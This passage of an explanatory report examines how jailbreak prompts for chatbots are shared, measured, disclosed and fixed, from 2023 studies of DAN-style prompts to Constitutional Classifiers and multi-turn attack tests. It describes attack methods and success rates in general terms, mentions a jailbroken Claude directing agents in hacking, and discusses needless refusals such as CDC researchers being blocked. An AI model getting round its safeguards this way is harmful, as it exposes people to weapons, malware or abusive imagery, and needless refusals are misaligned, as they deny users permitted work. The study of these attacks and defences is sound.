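Five of the 55 prompts had success rates above 95 percent on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. On GPT-3.5 alone, 15 of the 55 exceeded 95 percent. Of the 129 obscure prompts from smaller groups, 16 also exceeded 95 percent, and eight of those came from Discord. In 2023, someone with no technical skill could therefore get a highly effective jailbreak by copying prompts, if they were willing to try several.

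The average figures are less dramatic when compared with the first column. A typical jailbreak raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but by fewer than three on PaLM 2. Dolly answered most of the forbidden questions even without a jailbreak.

The researchers tested three filters available at the time on GPT-3.5. The best of them, OpenAI's own moderation service, lowered the average prompt's success rate by only 9 percentage points, though it lowered that of the single most effective prompt by 43. The other two filters made almost no difference to either rate.

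All of these scores are for models from 2023. In the tests described earlier, Ye and colleagues found that newer OpenAI models refuse nearly all standard jailbreaks.

### What counted as success

Because there were so many answers to score, the researchers used ChatGLM, one of the six models they were testing, to judge whether each response answered the question. A response that only introduced the subject, without the requested details, was supposed to count as a failure. When the researchers labelled 400 responses by hand, ChatGLM's labels matched theirs 89.8 percent of the time.

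Shen and colleagues go too far in arguing that this rule ensures that the successful answers could really cause harm, because the judge did not check whether an answer was correct. A model playing a character who must never admit ignorance is quite likely to make things up. If experts had counted only the answers that someone could use, the success rates would probably have been lower, perhaps much lower for technical subjects such as malware.

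The mix of questions matters even more. Averaged over the six models, the categories most "vulnerable" to jailbreaks were political lobbying (85.5 percent), legal opinion (79.4 percent) and pornography (76.1 percent). The study's figures for plain questions were higher in all three categories, averaging 93.0, 80.0 and 76.8 percent. The models were already answering most of these questions, so there was little for a jailbreak to override.

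Some of the questions were also rather mild. One legal question asked how to structure a will to reduce inheritance tax, and one political question asked for campaign emails tailored to different groups of voters. OpenAI had reasons to prohibit these uses, because bad legal advice can be costly and automated campaigning can be abused. But someone who gets a chatbot to discuss inheritance tax gains very little that they couldn't find in a library. One jailbreak even got in the way of an answer. It had ChatGPT play a sexual character, who then declined to write the campaign emails because they weren't part of the role.

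The figures for GPT-3.5 show where jailbreaks made a real difference.

| Category | Asked plainly | Average jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% |
| Physical harm | 11.3% | 60.3% |
| Hate speech | 13.3% | 58.7% |
| Privacy violations | 13.3% | 60.0% |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Financial advice | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% |

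Across the first six categories in the table, the average success rate rose from about 9 to 60 percent. Across the study's other seven categories, including four not shown here, it rose only from 69 to 76 percent. The study's overall average therefore understates how badly GPT-3.5's safeguards failed in categories where they had been working, and the categories it lists as most vulnerable are those where the safeguards had hardly worked beforehand.

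### The November 2023 update

Shen and colleagues repeated their tests on the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released on 6 November 2023. A June version had behaved much like the original from March, but the November version behaved very differently.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Asked plainly | Average jailbreak, large groups | Most effective jailbreak, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
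| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

Of the 55 prompts from the large groups, 39 now worked less than 10 percent of the time. The success rate for plain questions had not changed, so the model was apparently reacting to the jailbreak prompts rather than the subjects of the questions. When the researchers attached one of the failed prompts to a harmless sum, 1 + 1, the model refused to answer. They suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. After the update, users got more answers out of GPT-3.5 with a plain question than with a DAN prompt, the reverse of what had been true for most of 2023.

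After the update, three prompts from the smaller groups, two of them from Discord, still succeeded more than 80 percent of the time. Lightly rewording the well-known prompts also restored much of the success they had lost.

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of jailbreaks in their dataset, which runs from February to December 2023, and then left it unchanged. It missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. The public prompts were changing, but slowly enough that a detector retrained every week on its own classifications, with no new human labels, could keep up.

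### What a public collection misses

Shen and colleagues could study only prompts that people had posted in places the researchers could find. They found their six Discord servers by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and inspecting the 20 largest results, which would exclude small or unlisted servers. Some sharers had good reason to stay hidden, including the users who asked one another not to spread their prompts. The study also excludes prompts that were never posted, which may well have been among the best because OpenAI had less chance to find and block them.

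The method also favours jailbreaks that fit into a single block of text, because a long conversation in which an attacker gradually persuades a chatbot is harder to tag and repost.

The 803 accounts also include only the people who posted jailbreaks. The study has no data on how many people copied them or what they did with the answers. Thousands of people might have tried a popular DAN prompt once to make ChatGPT swear, while a fraudster used an obscure one every day. Nobody could distinguish these cases by counting posts.

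### Where prompts circulate now

Jailbreaking has become a smaller part of the general conversation about ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues analysed 137,154 posts on r/ChatGPT from the three years to November 2025. They group jailbreaks and content policy with other topics about adopting a new product, and the combined share of basic use and adoption topics fell over the period. They do not conclude that people stopped these activities, since users post about what seems new or exciting, and some discussions may have moved to more specialised forums.

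At least one specialised jailbreak forum, r/ChatGPTJailbreak, grew. It had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues described it in 2023. By December 2025 it had more than 229,000, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site.

Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) provide the best recent count of where prompts turn up. Their *PrompTrend* system monitored online communities between January and May 2025. Of the 198 distinct prompts they kept, 43 percent came from Discord, 31 percent from Reddit, 18 percent from the code-sharing site GitHub and 8 percent from security forums. The sample is small. It also excludes prompt-collection websites, so it cannot show whether the shift of late 2023 lasted. The three Reddit forums they name don't include r/ChatGPTJailbreak, so Reddit's true share was probably larger.

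Gasmi and colleagues tested these prompts, each in 71 reworded forms, on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the attempts, 2 percent produced harmful content, 53 percent were refused outright, and 45 percent ended in partial or ambiguous answers. The 2 percent isn't directly comparable with the 68.5 percent of 2023, because the researchers used different questions and a stricter rule, and many of the rewordings may have broken prompts that worked. They also rated each prompt's risk from 0 to 100, and none scored above 47. They take this to mean that severe jailbreaks are rare in community forums, though it could also mean that people who have one don't post it there.

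Platforms began to act against public sharing at the end of 2025. Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December, and PiunikaWeb reported that members had no warning. Reddit cited its rule against interfering with the normal use of Reddit. Briefly's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*, quoting WIRED, gives this rule as "don't break the site". Some users guessed that Reddit was protecting its data deals with AI companies.

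WIRED's reporting suggests a more immediate reason. As Mwende (2025) recounts in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, members of the forum had been exchanging ways to make Google's Gemini alter photographs of clothed women. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, and another user made it, so the first user didn't need a prompt. Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED alerted it, and a spokesperson cited its rules against non-consensual intimate images. In WIRED's limited tests, Gemini and ChatGPT produced such pictures in response to ordinary English requests.

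X, formerly Twitter, changed its terms in the same month, effective 15 January 2026. PiunikaWeb reported that the new text forbids jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls, and that offenders could lose their accounts. X's own summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), mentions only "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services". Such a rule plainly covers attacks on X's own chatbot, Grok, but less clearly covers posting a prompt written for another company's model. PiunikaWeb also reported that GitHub was removing repositories and that there were signs of a coordinated campaign by the platforms, but it gave no examples from GitHub and no evidence of coordination.

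The Reddit ban seems mostly to have moved the forum's members elsewhere. PiunikaWeb described former Reddit users filling Discord servers within hours of the ban, and others moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, which have no single owner who could remove them. People also share jailbreaks on Telegram. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* links to a 404 Media report on one such group. *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reported in July 2026 that a community of cybercriminals had begun testing and sharing a way around Claude's restrictions. Nobody has published a count that would show whether jailbreak sharing has shrunk since the Reddit ban or only become harder to see. If it has moved into closed groups, casual users will have more trouble finding a working prompt, but so will the researchers and companies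 that used to learn about new jailbreaks from public posts.

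## Why people publish prompts that work

Posting a jailbreak in public also shows it to the company that wants to block it. Some Discord users kept their prompts private for that reason, but many other people published theirs. In early 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, created Jailbreak Chat, a website where he collected prompts from Reddit and other forums, along with some of his own.

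Rachel Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, quotes Albert comparing each success to unlocking the next level of a game. He saw a refusal as a puzzle. ChatGPT would imitate Ernest Hemingway without a jailbreak, but Albert thought it did so better with one. A visitor to the site sent him a more dangerous prompt, which could get GPT-4 to give detailed instructions for a petrol bomb.

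Visitors to the site could add prompts, try other people's and vote them up or down by how well they worked, so a newcomer could start with those that others had found effective. One research team took 78 prompts from the site to study how jailbreaks are built. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, also drew on it for a collection of 448, leaving out prompts with negative votes. The votes were a rough guide at best, since a user who couldn't check an answer might well vote for a prompt that produced a confident but wrong one.

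OpenAI's public response was mixed. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but that it would warn, suspend or ban users who kept trying to get content its policies prohibited. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme to pay people for reporting flaws. He called "democratized red teaming" one of the reasons OpenAI released its models. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does.

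### Fun, credit and protest

The best evidence on motives comes from Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, ChatGPT's first two months. They approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

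More than half of the participants attacked language models just for fun, usually in their own time. "Does it need a purpose?" one of them asked. Another described wondering whether a model would do something, then getting trapped in a trance of trial and error for an hour or two. People set one another challenges, such as getting a model to suggest crimes, and one participant had friends and family play too.

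An audience made experimenting with prompts more rewarding. Many participants mentioned social credit or attention online, and one had reached about 100,000 people with a comic ChatGPT rewrite. For a former improvisational comedian, publishing the result and answering replies were part of the play. Others hoped their public experiments would lead to paid work. Participants borrowed freely from one another but were careful to give credit, so publishing a prompt also built its writer's reputation.

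Many participants were also worried about harm. One wanted to show the public, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that the company did not have its technology under control. Another wanted software developers to know about prompt injection because there were some applications they should not build without a fix. That participant had explained the attack to the owners of a website that generated illustrated children's stories. The owners tried it, and the site produced pictures of beheadings.

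Inie and colleagues call the activity non-malicious, but their method was very unlikely to find malice. They recruited people who jailbroke models openly and relied on what those people said about their own intentions. The researchers acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes. The study explains why people publish jailbreaks, but it can't show the motives of people who keep their jailbreaks secret, or what readers do with the published ones.

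Annoyance at needless refusals was another common motive. It led the student who posted an early DAN prompt to look for a "neutral" ChatGPT. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that he used a jailbreak because ChatGPT refused to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. The chatbot eventually picked Gonzaga University.

The best-known of the later hobbyists uses the name Pliny the Prompter, or Pliny the Liberator, and started jailbreaking models in 2023. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, Pliny posted a working jailbreak about four hours later. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), Pliny described an intense dislike of being told not to do something, and a feeling of personal victory over the companies' researchers. Pliny also wanted to show that restrictions on models were largely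 futile, and argued that they blocked useful things such as humour, songs and medical analysis. (A later section covers Pliny's claim about Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.)

Pliny wanted developers to remove the restrictions, while the participant who criticised Altman wanted people to worry that the restrictions were failing. Both had reason to publish prompts that worked, so it is hard to tell from a published jailbreak whether its author wants AI companies to be more cautious or less.

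### How much skill a jailbreak takes

Pliny and the people in Inie's study had practised a great deal. Yu and colleagues tested a broader group of 92 people, all of whom had used ChatGPT before. The researchers classed the half who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below on a scale of 1 to 10 as novices, and the rest as experts. Each participant had unlimited attempts to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but gave no examples.

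Of the 46 novices, 39 began by just asking for the story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. All of these plain requests failed. Nearly half of the novices then made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those failed too. With more attempts, novices often succeeded. Some reinvented known types of jailbreak, and a few came up with a new disguise for the request that eventually worked for everyone who tried it. Experts were still more likely to get a detailed story and to succeed in several ways, while some novices never got past a refusal.

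The researchers also let half of each group use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. These participants' best answers did not differ significantly from those of people working alone. A gap as large as the one observed would appear about 12 percent of the time even if the help made no difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that people don't need AI assistance to write a jailbreak. That seems right for this task, though groups of 46 are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

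Automation made a bigger difference. The researchers built a system in which one AI model repeatedly reworded a failed prompt and another scored the results. They ran it on 766 prompts that had failed in the study, with up to 100 rounds each, and 729 (95 percent) eventually produced a fake news story.

Jailbreaking took little skill in this study, which tested one fairly easy case. Anyone can judge whether a fake news story is believable, but a novice who asked for malware might not know whether the code worked. GPT-3.5 was also much easier to jailbreak than current models. Participants rated their own expertise, and few gave themselves 8 or higher, so the study provides little evidence about what the most skilled attackers could do.

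### Publishing an automated attack

The hobbyists mostly published individual prompts. In July 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and Google DeepMind published a program that could produce new ones automatically. Their paper, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), reports that many of the attacks they developed on small open-weight models also worked on commercial chatbots. Slides about the work, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2023), report that the attacks raised the success rate from 2 to 87 percent on GPT-3.5, from 0 to 66 percent on Google's PaLM 2, and from 0 to only 2 percent on Claude 2.

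Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. In the New York Times, Cade Metz (2023) named only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and reported that the researchers had told them earlier the same week. That would have given the three companies a few days at most, which might be enough to block particular prompts but not to retrain a model.

Zou and colleagues wrote that they were disclosing the work "in full", but they released only a few example prompts with the paper and code, and withheld others to limit misuse. Their website showed chatbot answers that they considered vague or indirect enough to do relatively little harm. Anyone with the skill and equipment to run the code could still generate more prompts, but withholding some may have hindered people who could only copy and paste.

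Zou and colleagues published their techniques partly because they thought any dedicated team would eventually have discovered them. The techniques were straightforward and resembled earlier work. Handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread, so the researchers expected the attacks to add little harm "for the time being", but they thought the danger would grow as companies gave language models more freedom to act on their own. According to the slides, a chatbot that said mean things wasn't very harmful yet, but a program that could read the web and take actions automatically would be "pretty scary". The researchers wanted to raise the alarm before such programs became common.

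In response, OpenAI said it appreciated the disclosure, Google said it would keep improving the safeguards in its Bard chatbot, and Anthropic's Michael Sellitto said there was "more work to be done".

### The case for publication and the objections

One argument for publishing jailbreak prompts is that developers fix the flaws that become public. OpenAI's November 2023 update, for instance, blocked most of the widely shared prompts. Publication also helps defenders who don't work for the developer. Some professional red teamers in Inie's study built their first set of tools from Twitter posts, and Piet and colleagues trained their detector on public jailbreaks. In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, a response to Zou's paper, the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that inspecting open systems was essential to learning how to protect closed ones.

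But a developer can repair a flaw that it learns about privately, so publication must add something that a private report would not, such as embarrassment or outside help. It also gives attackers a head start whenever the repair comes later. Anyone could copy Pliny's prompt for GPT-4o until OpenAI blocked it. Repairs can be narrow as well. Schneier noted that OpenAI could block the particular example in Zou's paper but that there were infinitely many others. In May 2026 The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, described how researchers in Italy had used poetic language to get 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls. (The next section examines how long published prompts keep working after a fix.)

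A company can change the chatbot it runs on its own computers to block a published prompt, but it can't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so the prompt can keep working on those copies. A prompt that works on several companies' products also stays useful until the last company blocks it.

Supporters of publication also argue that attackers would find the same jailbreaks anyway. Many of Yu's novices succeeded without seeing an example, which supports this argument. Zou and colleagues, however, referred to what a dedicated team could discover, and most people who might misuse a chatbot are not part of one. Copying a published prompt takes none of the skill or patience needed to find it. Forty-one of Yu's experts tried to imitate existing jailbreaks, and some reused the same keywords. This suggests that people used public examples when they had them,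 though it doesn't prove that published prompts caused the experts' better results.

Zou's own paper also gives some reason to doubt that others would soon have found the attack. The researchers asked why nobody had found such a simple method before, and noted that some earlier teams had reported failing to produce reliable attacks by automatic search. On one test, the best earlier method they tried succeeded 25 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for theirs. Other researchers might have matched that result within months, but even a few months could help a developer working on a defence.

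The strength of this argument also depends on how hard jailbreaking is. In 2023, when ordinary users could improvise a jailbreak for GPT-3.5, one more published prompt helped an attacker little. Newer models refuse most standard jailbreaks, so a working prompt is harder to find, and publishing one is more help to people who could not have found it themselves.

Another argument is that users deserve to know when safeguards don't work. After Yu's experiment, 33 of the 92 participants said they were astonished that a seemingly secure model could be manipulated, and 8 said they trusted it less. Businesses have even more need to know, since they may be about to connect a model to customer records or payments. The children's story site shows how easily a developer can overlook the problem.

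Most users could learn this from a general warning, though. A researcher can name the affected products, describe the kind of harm and report how often the attack succeeded without printing a working prompt. But other researchers can't use such a warning to reproduce the result or test a defence against it, and a company can more easily dismiss a claim that outsiders can't check. One compromise is to publish the findings and give the working prompts only to the affected developers and to researchers who need them. Someone then has to decide who qualifies, and might exclude an amateur like Albert.

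Only one person in Inie's study reported being criticised for publishing jailbreaks. A reader had complained that the participant was turning them into a new craze by publicising them. Another participant thought that a rude answer hardly matters if only the person typing sees it, but that an attack affecting other people does. On that view, a prompt that helps a stranger break into a company's computers needs far more justification than one that makes a chatbot swear.

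In 2023, Zou and colleagues claimed that publishing their attack would do little harm, but explicitly limited that claim to the time being. By the end of 2025, attackers had used a jailbroken Claude to direct other AI agents in real hacking operations. The 2023 argument therefore can't simply be applied to a similar attack discovered today, because both the potential harm and the need for warning are now greater.

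### Private reports, bounties and legal protection

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately and allowing time for a repair before making it public. This avoids much of the choice between secrecy and publication. It is still used, for example with the method for exposing hidden reasoning that Willison described in August 2026. Yu and colleagues also sent their prompts to developers.

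A researcher who finds a flaw in conventional software can often report it to a single company, which then fixes it. A jailbreak may affect a dozen companies' models, and there may be no complete fix. If the researcher waits for one, the public may never learn about the flaw. Publishing after a fixed deadline avoids this, but the attack may still work at that point. If a company ignores the report, the researcher has little leverage apart from the threat to publish.

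Bounties give people a financial reason to report jailbreaks privately. Brockman suggested them in 2023, and they have since become a familiar method, which Anthropic used to test its Constitutional Classifiers. Some bounties require the tester to agree not to publish the prompt. This keeps the jailbreak from people who would copy it, but it also lets the company decide what outsiders learn about the failure.

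Pliny objects to that arrangement. According to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, the notes to a December 2025 podcast, Pliny did not take part in a $30,000 Anthropic bounty and demanded that the company release the data from the challenge. Pliny also complained of software bugs, faulty judging and changes to the goal, though this is only one side's account. Pliny belongs to BT6, a group of 28 hackers that turns down work if it can't publish the resulting data.

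Inie's interviews suggest why money alone may not persuade other hobbyists. Someone who jailbreaks models for fun and recognition loses much of that reward by agreeing to keep quiet. A bounty program could restore some of the recognition by naming the finder and letting them publish a report without the working prompt. Bounties also cover only the flaws a company chooses to pay for. A bounty for jailbreaks about chemical weapons offers nothing to a user who objects to the chatbot refusing harmless questions.

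Legal protection would help people who test models without an invitation. In computer security, a company can offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers who follow stated rules. For chatbots, the promise would also need to cover account bans, because a tester who loses access can't continue the work. OpenAI's statements in 2023 gave testers no such assurance, since they encouraged people to push the limits but threatened to ban those who persisted. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that there were no clear laws on jailbreaking. Pliny had received warnings from the companies but never a ban, and believed that most of them saw public jailbreaking as a service.

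That kind of tolerance is weak protection, because a company can withdraw it at any time. Even a formal promise from a company doesn't bind prosecutors, so full protection would need a change in the law or in how governments enforce it.

Any such protection has to define good faith. The text of a prompt does little to establish it, because a researcher testing whether a model will write malware may type exactly what a criminal would. Conduct is easier to check, so a safe harbour could require testers to use their own accounts, leave other people's data alone, stop once they have shown the flaw, and report it promptly. Someone who posts a working prompt within hours of a model's release, as Pliny did with GPT-4o, would probably fall outside those rules, even if they meant to warn the public.

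## Whether published prompts keep working after a fix

A company that says it has fixed a jailbreak could have done any of several things, some of which last longer than others. Blocking the exact wording is quick but does not stop close variants. Training the model to refuse similar prompts stops more of them, though the company may have to repeat the work for its next model. A safety classifier can stay in place when the model behind it changes, but it usually covers only a few subjects.

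Outsiders can rarely see which fix a company has made, so they have to try the prompt again. Shen and colleagues did this after OpenAI's November 2023 update and found that it stopped most well-known prompts until someone reworded them. Security researcher Dave Kuszmar and Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, have since retested jailbreaks they had reported themselves.

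### Two jailbreaks on eight companies' chatbots

The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) is a public warning about flaws in most of the leading chatbots. The centre, at Carnegie Mellon University, collects reports of software flaws, passes them to the companies responsible and later publishes them. Kuszmar reported the first jailbreak, which he called Inception, and Jacob Liddle the second.

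Inception worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. The second jailbreak worked on all of these except Meta AI. Each jailbreak used almost the same wording on every chatbot it worked on. Christopher Cullen, who wrote the note, took this as a sign of a weakness common to many AI systems. The companies trained their models separately but on similar text and with similar methods, so their refusal training may well have had the same gaps.

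Cullen called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get instructions about drugs, weapons, phishing emails or malware. The note describes both methods in general terms and contains no working prompt.

The centre coordinated disclosure with the companies but gave them unequal notice. It told Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published the note on 25 April, so the first five companies had 50 days to prepare and X had 17.

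According to the note, various companies had sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it includes only DeepSeek's statement. The centre recorded that it had received no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X, and listed their status as unknown. Microsoft has no entry. The note therefore doesn't show which companies changed something, what they changed, or whether anyone tried the jailbreaks again afterwards.

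DeepSeek wrote that its model had invented the "system prompt" and "internal parameters" in the example the company received, so no real information had leaked. It accepted that someone had bypassed the model's restrictions but considered this a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. The centre recorded DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Inception, though the same note lists it among the affected products. These categories suit conventional software, where a product either contains the faulty code or doesn't, but a company can agree that a jailbreak prompt worked and still deny that it has a vulnerability.

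A warning about conventional software also normally lists the flawed version and the fixed one, so customers can check which they are running. The note gives no version numbers for the chatbots. They would have been of limited use, because a company can change a chatbot on its own servers at any time without telling anyone.

### A report marked "resolved"

Kuszmar (2026) described several flaws that could be exploited in nearly all the major language models in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He wanted companies to slow down their releases and be more open about their systems, and he called for large-scale safety research before society became more dependent on language models.

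iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item of 5 December, tells what happened next. With colleagues from the CERT centre, Kuszmar had found seven ways to jailbreak language models. The models had given him recipes for petrol bombs, directions for making methamphetamine, and advice on setting up a plant to enrich uranium for weapons. Claude was vulnerable to two of the seven methods. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock market flotation, he tried Inception on Claude again, with exactly the same prompts, and it worked.

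Kuszmar says Anthropic did not answer his reports, and the company does not appear to have replied in public either. The evidence for the retest is therefore his own account. If it is accurate, a prompt the company had known about since March 2025 worked on its chatbot in late 2026.

The prompt may not have worked throughout. Anthropic has replaced its models several times since the CERT note, each with its own safety training, and a repair to one model could easily have been missing from a later one. Programmers call the return of an old fault a regression, and they guard against it by rerunning old tests before each release. An AI company can do the same by keeping every jailbreak it receives and trying them all on each new model. Anthropic may also have used "resolved" in a weaker sense, for instance to mean that staff had reviewed the answers and decided they were not dangerous enough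 to need a repair.

Kuszmar argues that even the most basic blacklist, a list of banned phrases, would have caught his prompts. It would have stopped people who copied the text exactly, which is the easiest case for a defender, but not people who reworded it.

The seriousness of the retest result depends on which questions Claude answered. Anthropic first added Constitutional Classifiers to a released model in May 2025, a month after the CERT note. If Claude gave Kuszmar a petrol bomb recipe, its refusal training failed on a subject the classifiers were never meant to cover. Detailed advice on enriching uranium for weapons would be a much more serious failure, because the classifiers should have blocked it even if the refusal training failed.

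### Mindgard's image prompts

In May 2026 Mindgard told OpenAI about a problem with ChatGPT's images. According to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026), Mindgard had slightly altered a harmless prompt popular online, and ChatGPT responded with violent and sexual images that the prompt had not explicitly requested. Some showed dead women. Jim Nightingale, the researcher who described the work, wrote that the images had left him in tears.

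Mindgard had apparently received no reply to its report when it published its account on 22 June. OpenAI told the BBC that it uses multiple safeguards to prevent such images. According to its safety documentation, text classifiers check the request before ChatGPT makes an image, and a reasoning model checks the result before the user sees it. The classifiers had little to detect, because the prompt did not openly ask for anything forbidden. The reasoning model's failure is harder to explain, because that model examines the image itself.

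Mindgard had already seen one of OpenAI's fixes fail. In February 2026 it described how it had got ChatGPT to produce nude images, make them more explicit and add the faces of public figures. After OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, Mindgard altered the prompt and still got objectionable images. The fix had evidently covered the reported wording, or something close to it, but left the underlying weakness. Mindgard sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but the 2023 update had failed in the same way.

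In July Mindgard told the news site Axios that the prompt from May also worked on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, and had produced images of nude women and bloody body parts. The images looked more stylised than ChatGPT's. *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that Axios journalists tried the prompt themselves and Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard had given Axios a video of the jailbreak working the previous weekend, and said that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. SpaceXAI did not respond to a request for comment.

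Both accounts can be accurate, because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose, as an invented example, that a prompt works on 1 attempt in 20 and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing nothing but refusals is then:

- in 10 attempts: 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent
- in 100 attempts: 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent

If a prompt still works occasionally after a fix, a journalist who tries it ten times will probably conclude that it has stopped working, while a researcher who tries it a hundred times will almost certainly get it to work. This makes a fix much harder to confirm than to disprove, since a single success disproves it. To be 95 percent confident that a prompt works less than 1 percent of the time, a company has to see 299 refusals in a row (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 percent), and that result covers only one wording of the prompt.

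Newer image models had similar problems. *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that in October, security researchers got nude images from recent OpenAI and Google models with a method that reportedly worked fairly consistently.

### What a strong safeguard costs an attacker

Anthropic's tests of its Constitutional Classifiers show that a company can make attacks much harder by concentrating on a few subjects. None of the 183 people who attacked the first version found a universal jailbreak. But that version was a prototype, and it was impractical for ordinary use because it refused many harmless questions and needed a lot of extra computing.

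Anthropic then built a more practical version of the classifiers and tested it on 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86 percent of the prompts worked without the classifiers and 4.4 percent worked with them. The classifiers raised Claude's refusal rate on ordinary customers' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent.

In February 2025 Anthropic put this version online for a week and invited anyone to attack it. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with it and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four of them got answers to all eight questions. One used a universal jailbreak, another used something close to one, and the other two needed different jailbreaks for different questions. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

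A member of the public found a universal jailbreak within a week. The 3,700 hours include the time of everyone who failed, so a skilled attacker may need far less. But someone who sends a company hundreds of suspicious requests in ordinary use risks losing their account before finding anything.

In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor that evaluates the request and the answer together, because an answer that looks innocent alone may look different beside the question. The earlier system had evaluated them separately. To save computing, a lightweight check monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Zhang and colleagues had found that such activity can reveal harm even while a model continues writing.

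| | Version of early 2025 | Successor of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Time spent attacking it | about 3,700 hours | about 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 1 | 0 |

The successor's testers made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. The last two rows of the table compare results from different groups of testers under different conditions, so they don't prove the successor is stronger. The first two rows are better evidence of progress. A company is more likely to keep a safeguard switched on if it adds 1 percent to running costs than if it adds nearly a quarter.

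A classifier that wrongly blocks 0.05 percent of conversations can still be a serious nuisance, depending on whom it blocks. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations come from biologists doing legitimate work. If all 500 wrongly blocked conversations are theirs, half of their conversations fail. Constantin (2026) reports a real case of needless refusal in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*: Claude blocked researchers from the CDC, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. Either a classifier or refusal training could have caused the block, and the case doesn't show which one did.

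The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how hard an attack is by how long it takes experts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model and more than 7 hours in the second, roughly 40 times as long. They also found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested.

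Seven hours of work is a considerable obstacle to someone acting on impulse, but not to a determined group with the right skills. It also gives the company's monitoring staff time to notice a long series of failed attempts. The comparison covers only two models, so it doesn't establish a trend across the industry. The institute also found that protection varied widely between companies and between subjects.

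These hours measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak, not to copy one. Strong safeguards therefore protect best while the finder keeps the prompt private, or when the company blocks it soon after it becomes public. A slow or careless fix can allow more damage when the published prompt was harder to find.

### Cisco's test of 15 models

Conley and Chang tested for Cisco 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Their May 2026 report, *Proprietary Problems*, compares attacks that consist of one prompt and one answer with attacks in which the attacker continues the conversation and adapts to the model's answers.

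They sent each of the 15 models the same 2,006 single prompts, or 30,090 in all. They also made 6,986 attacks within 1,456 longer conversations, or about 466 per model. The table gives the attack success rates for six of the models.

| Model | Single prompt | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
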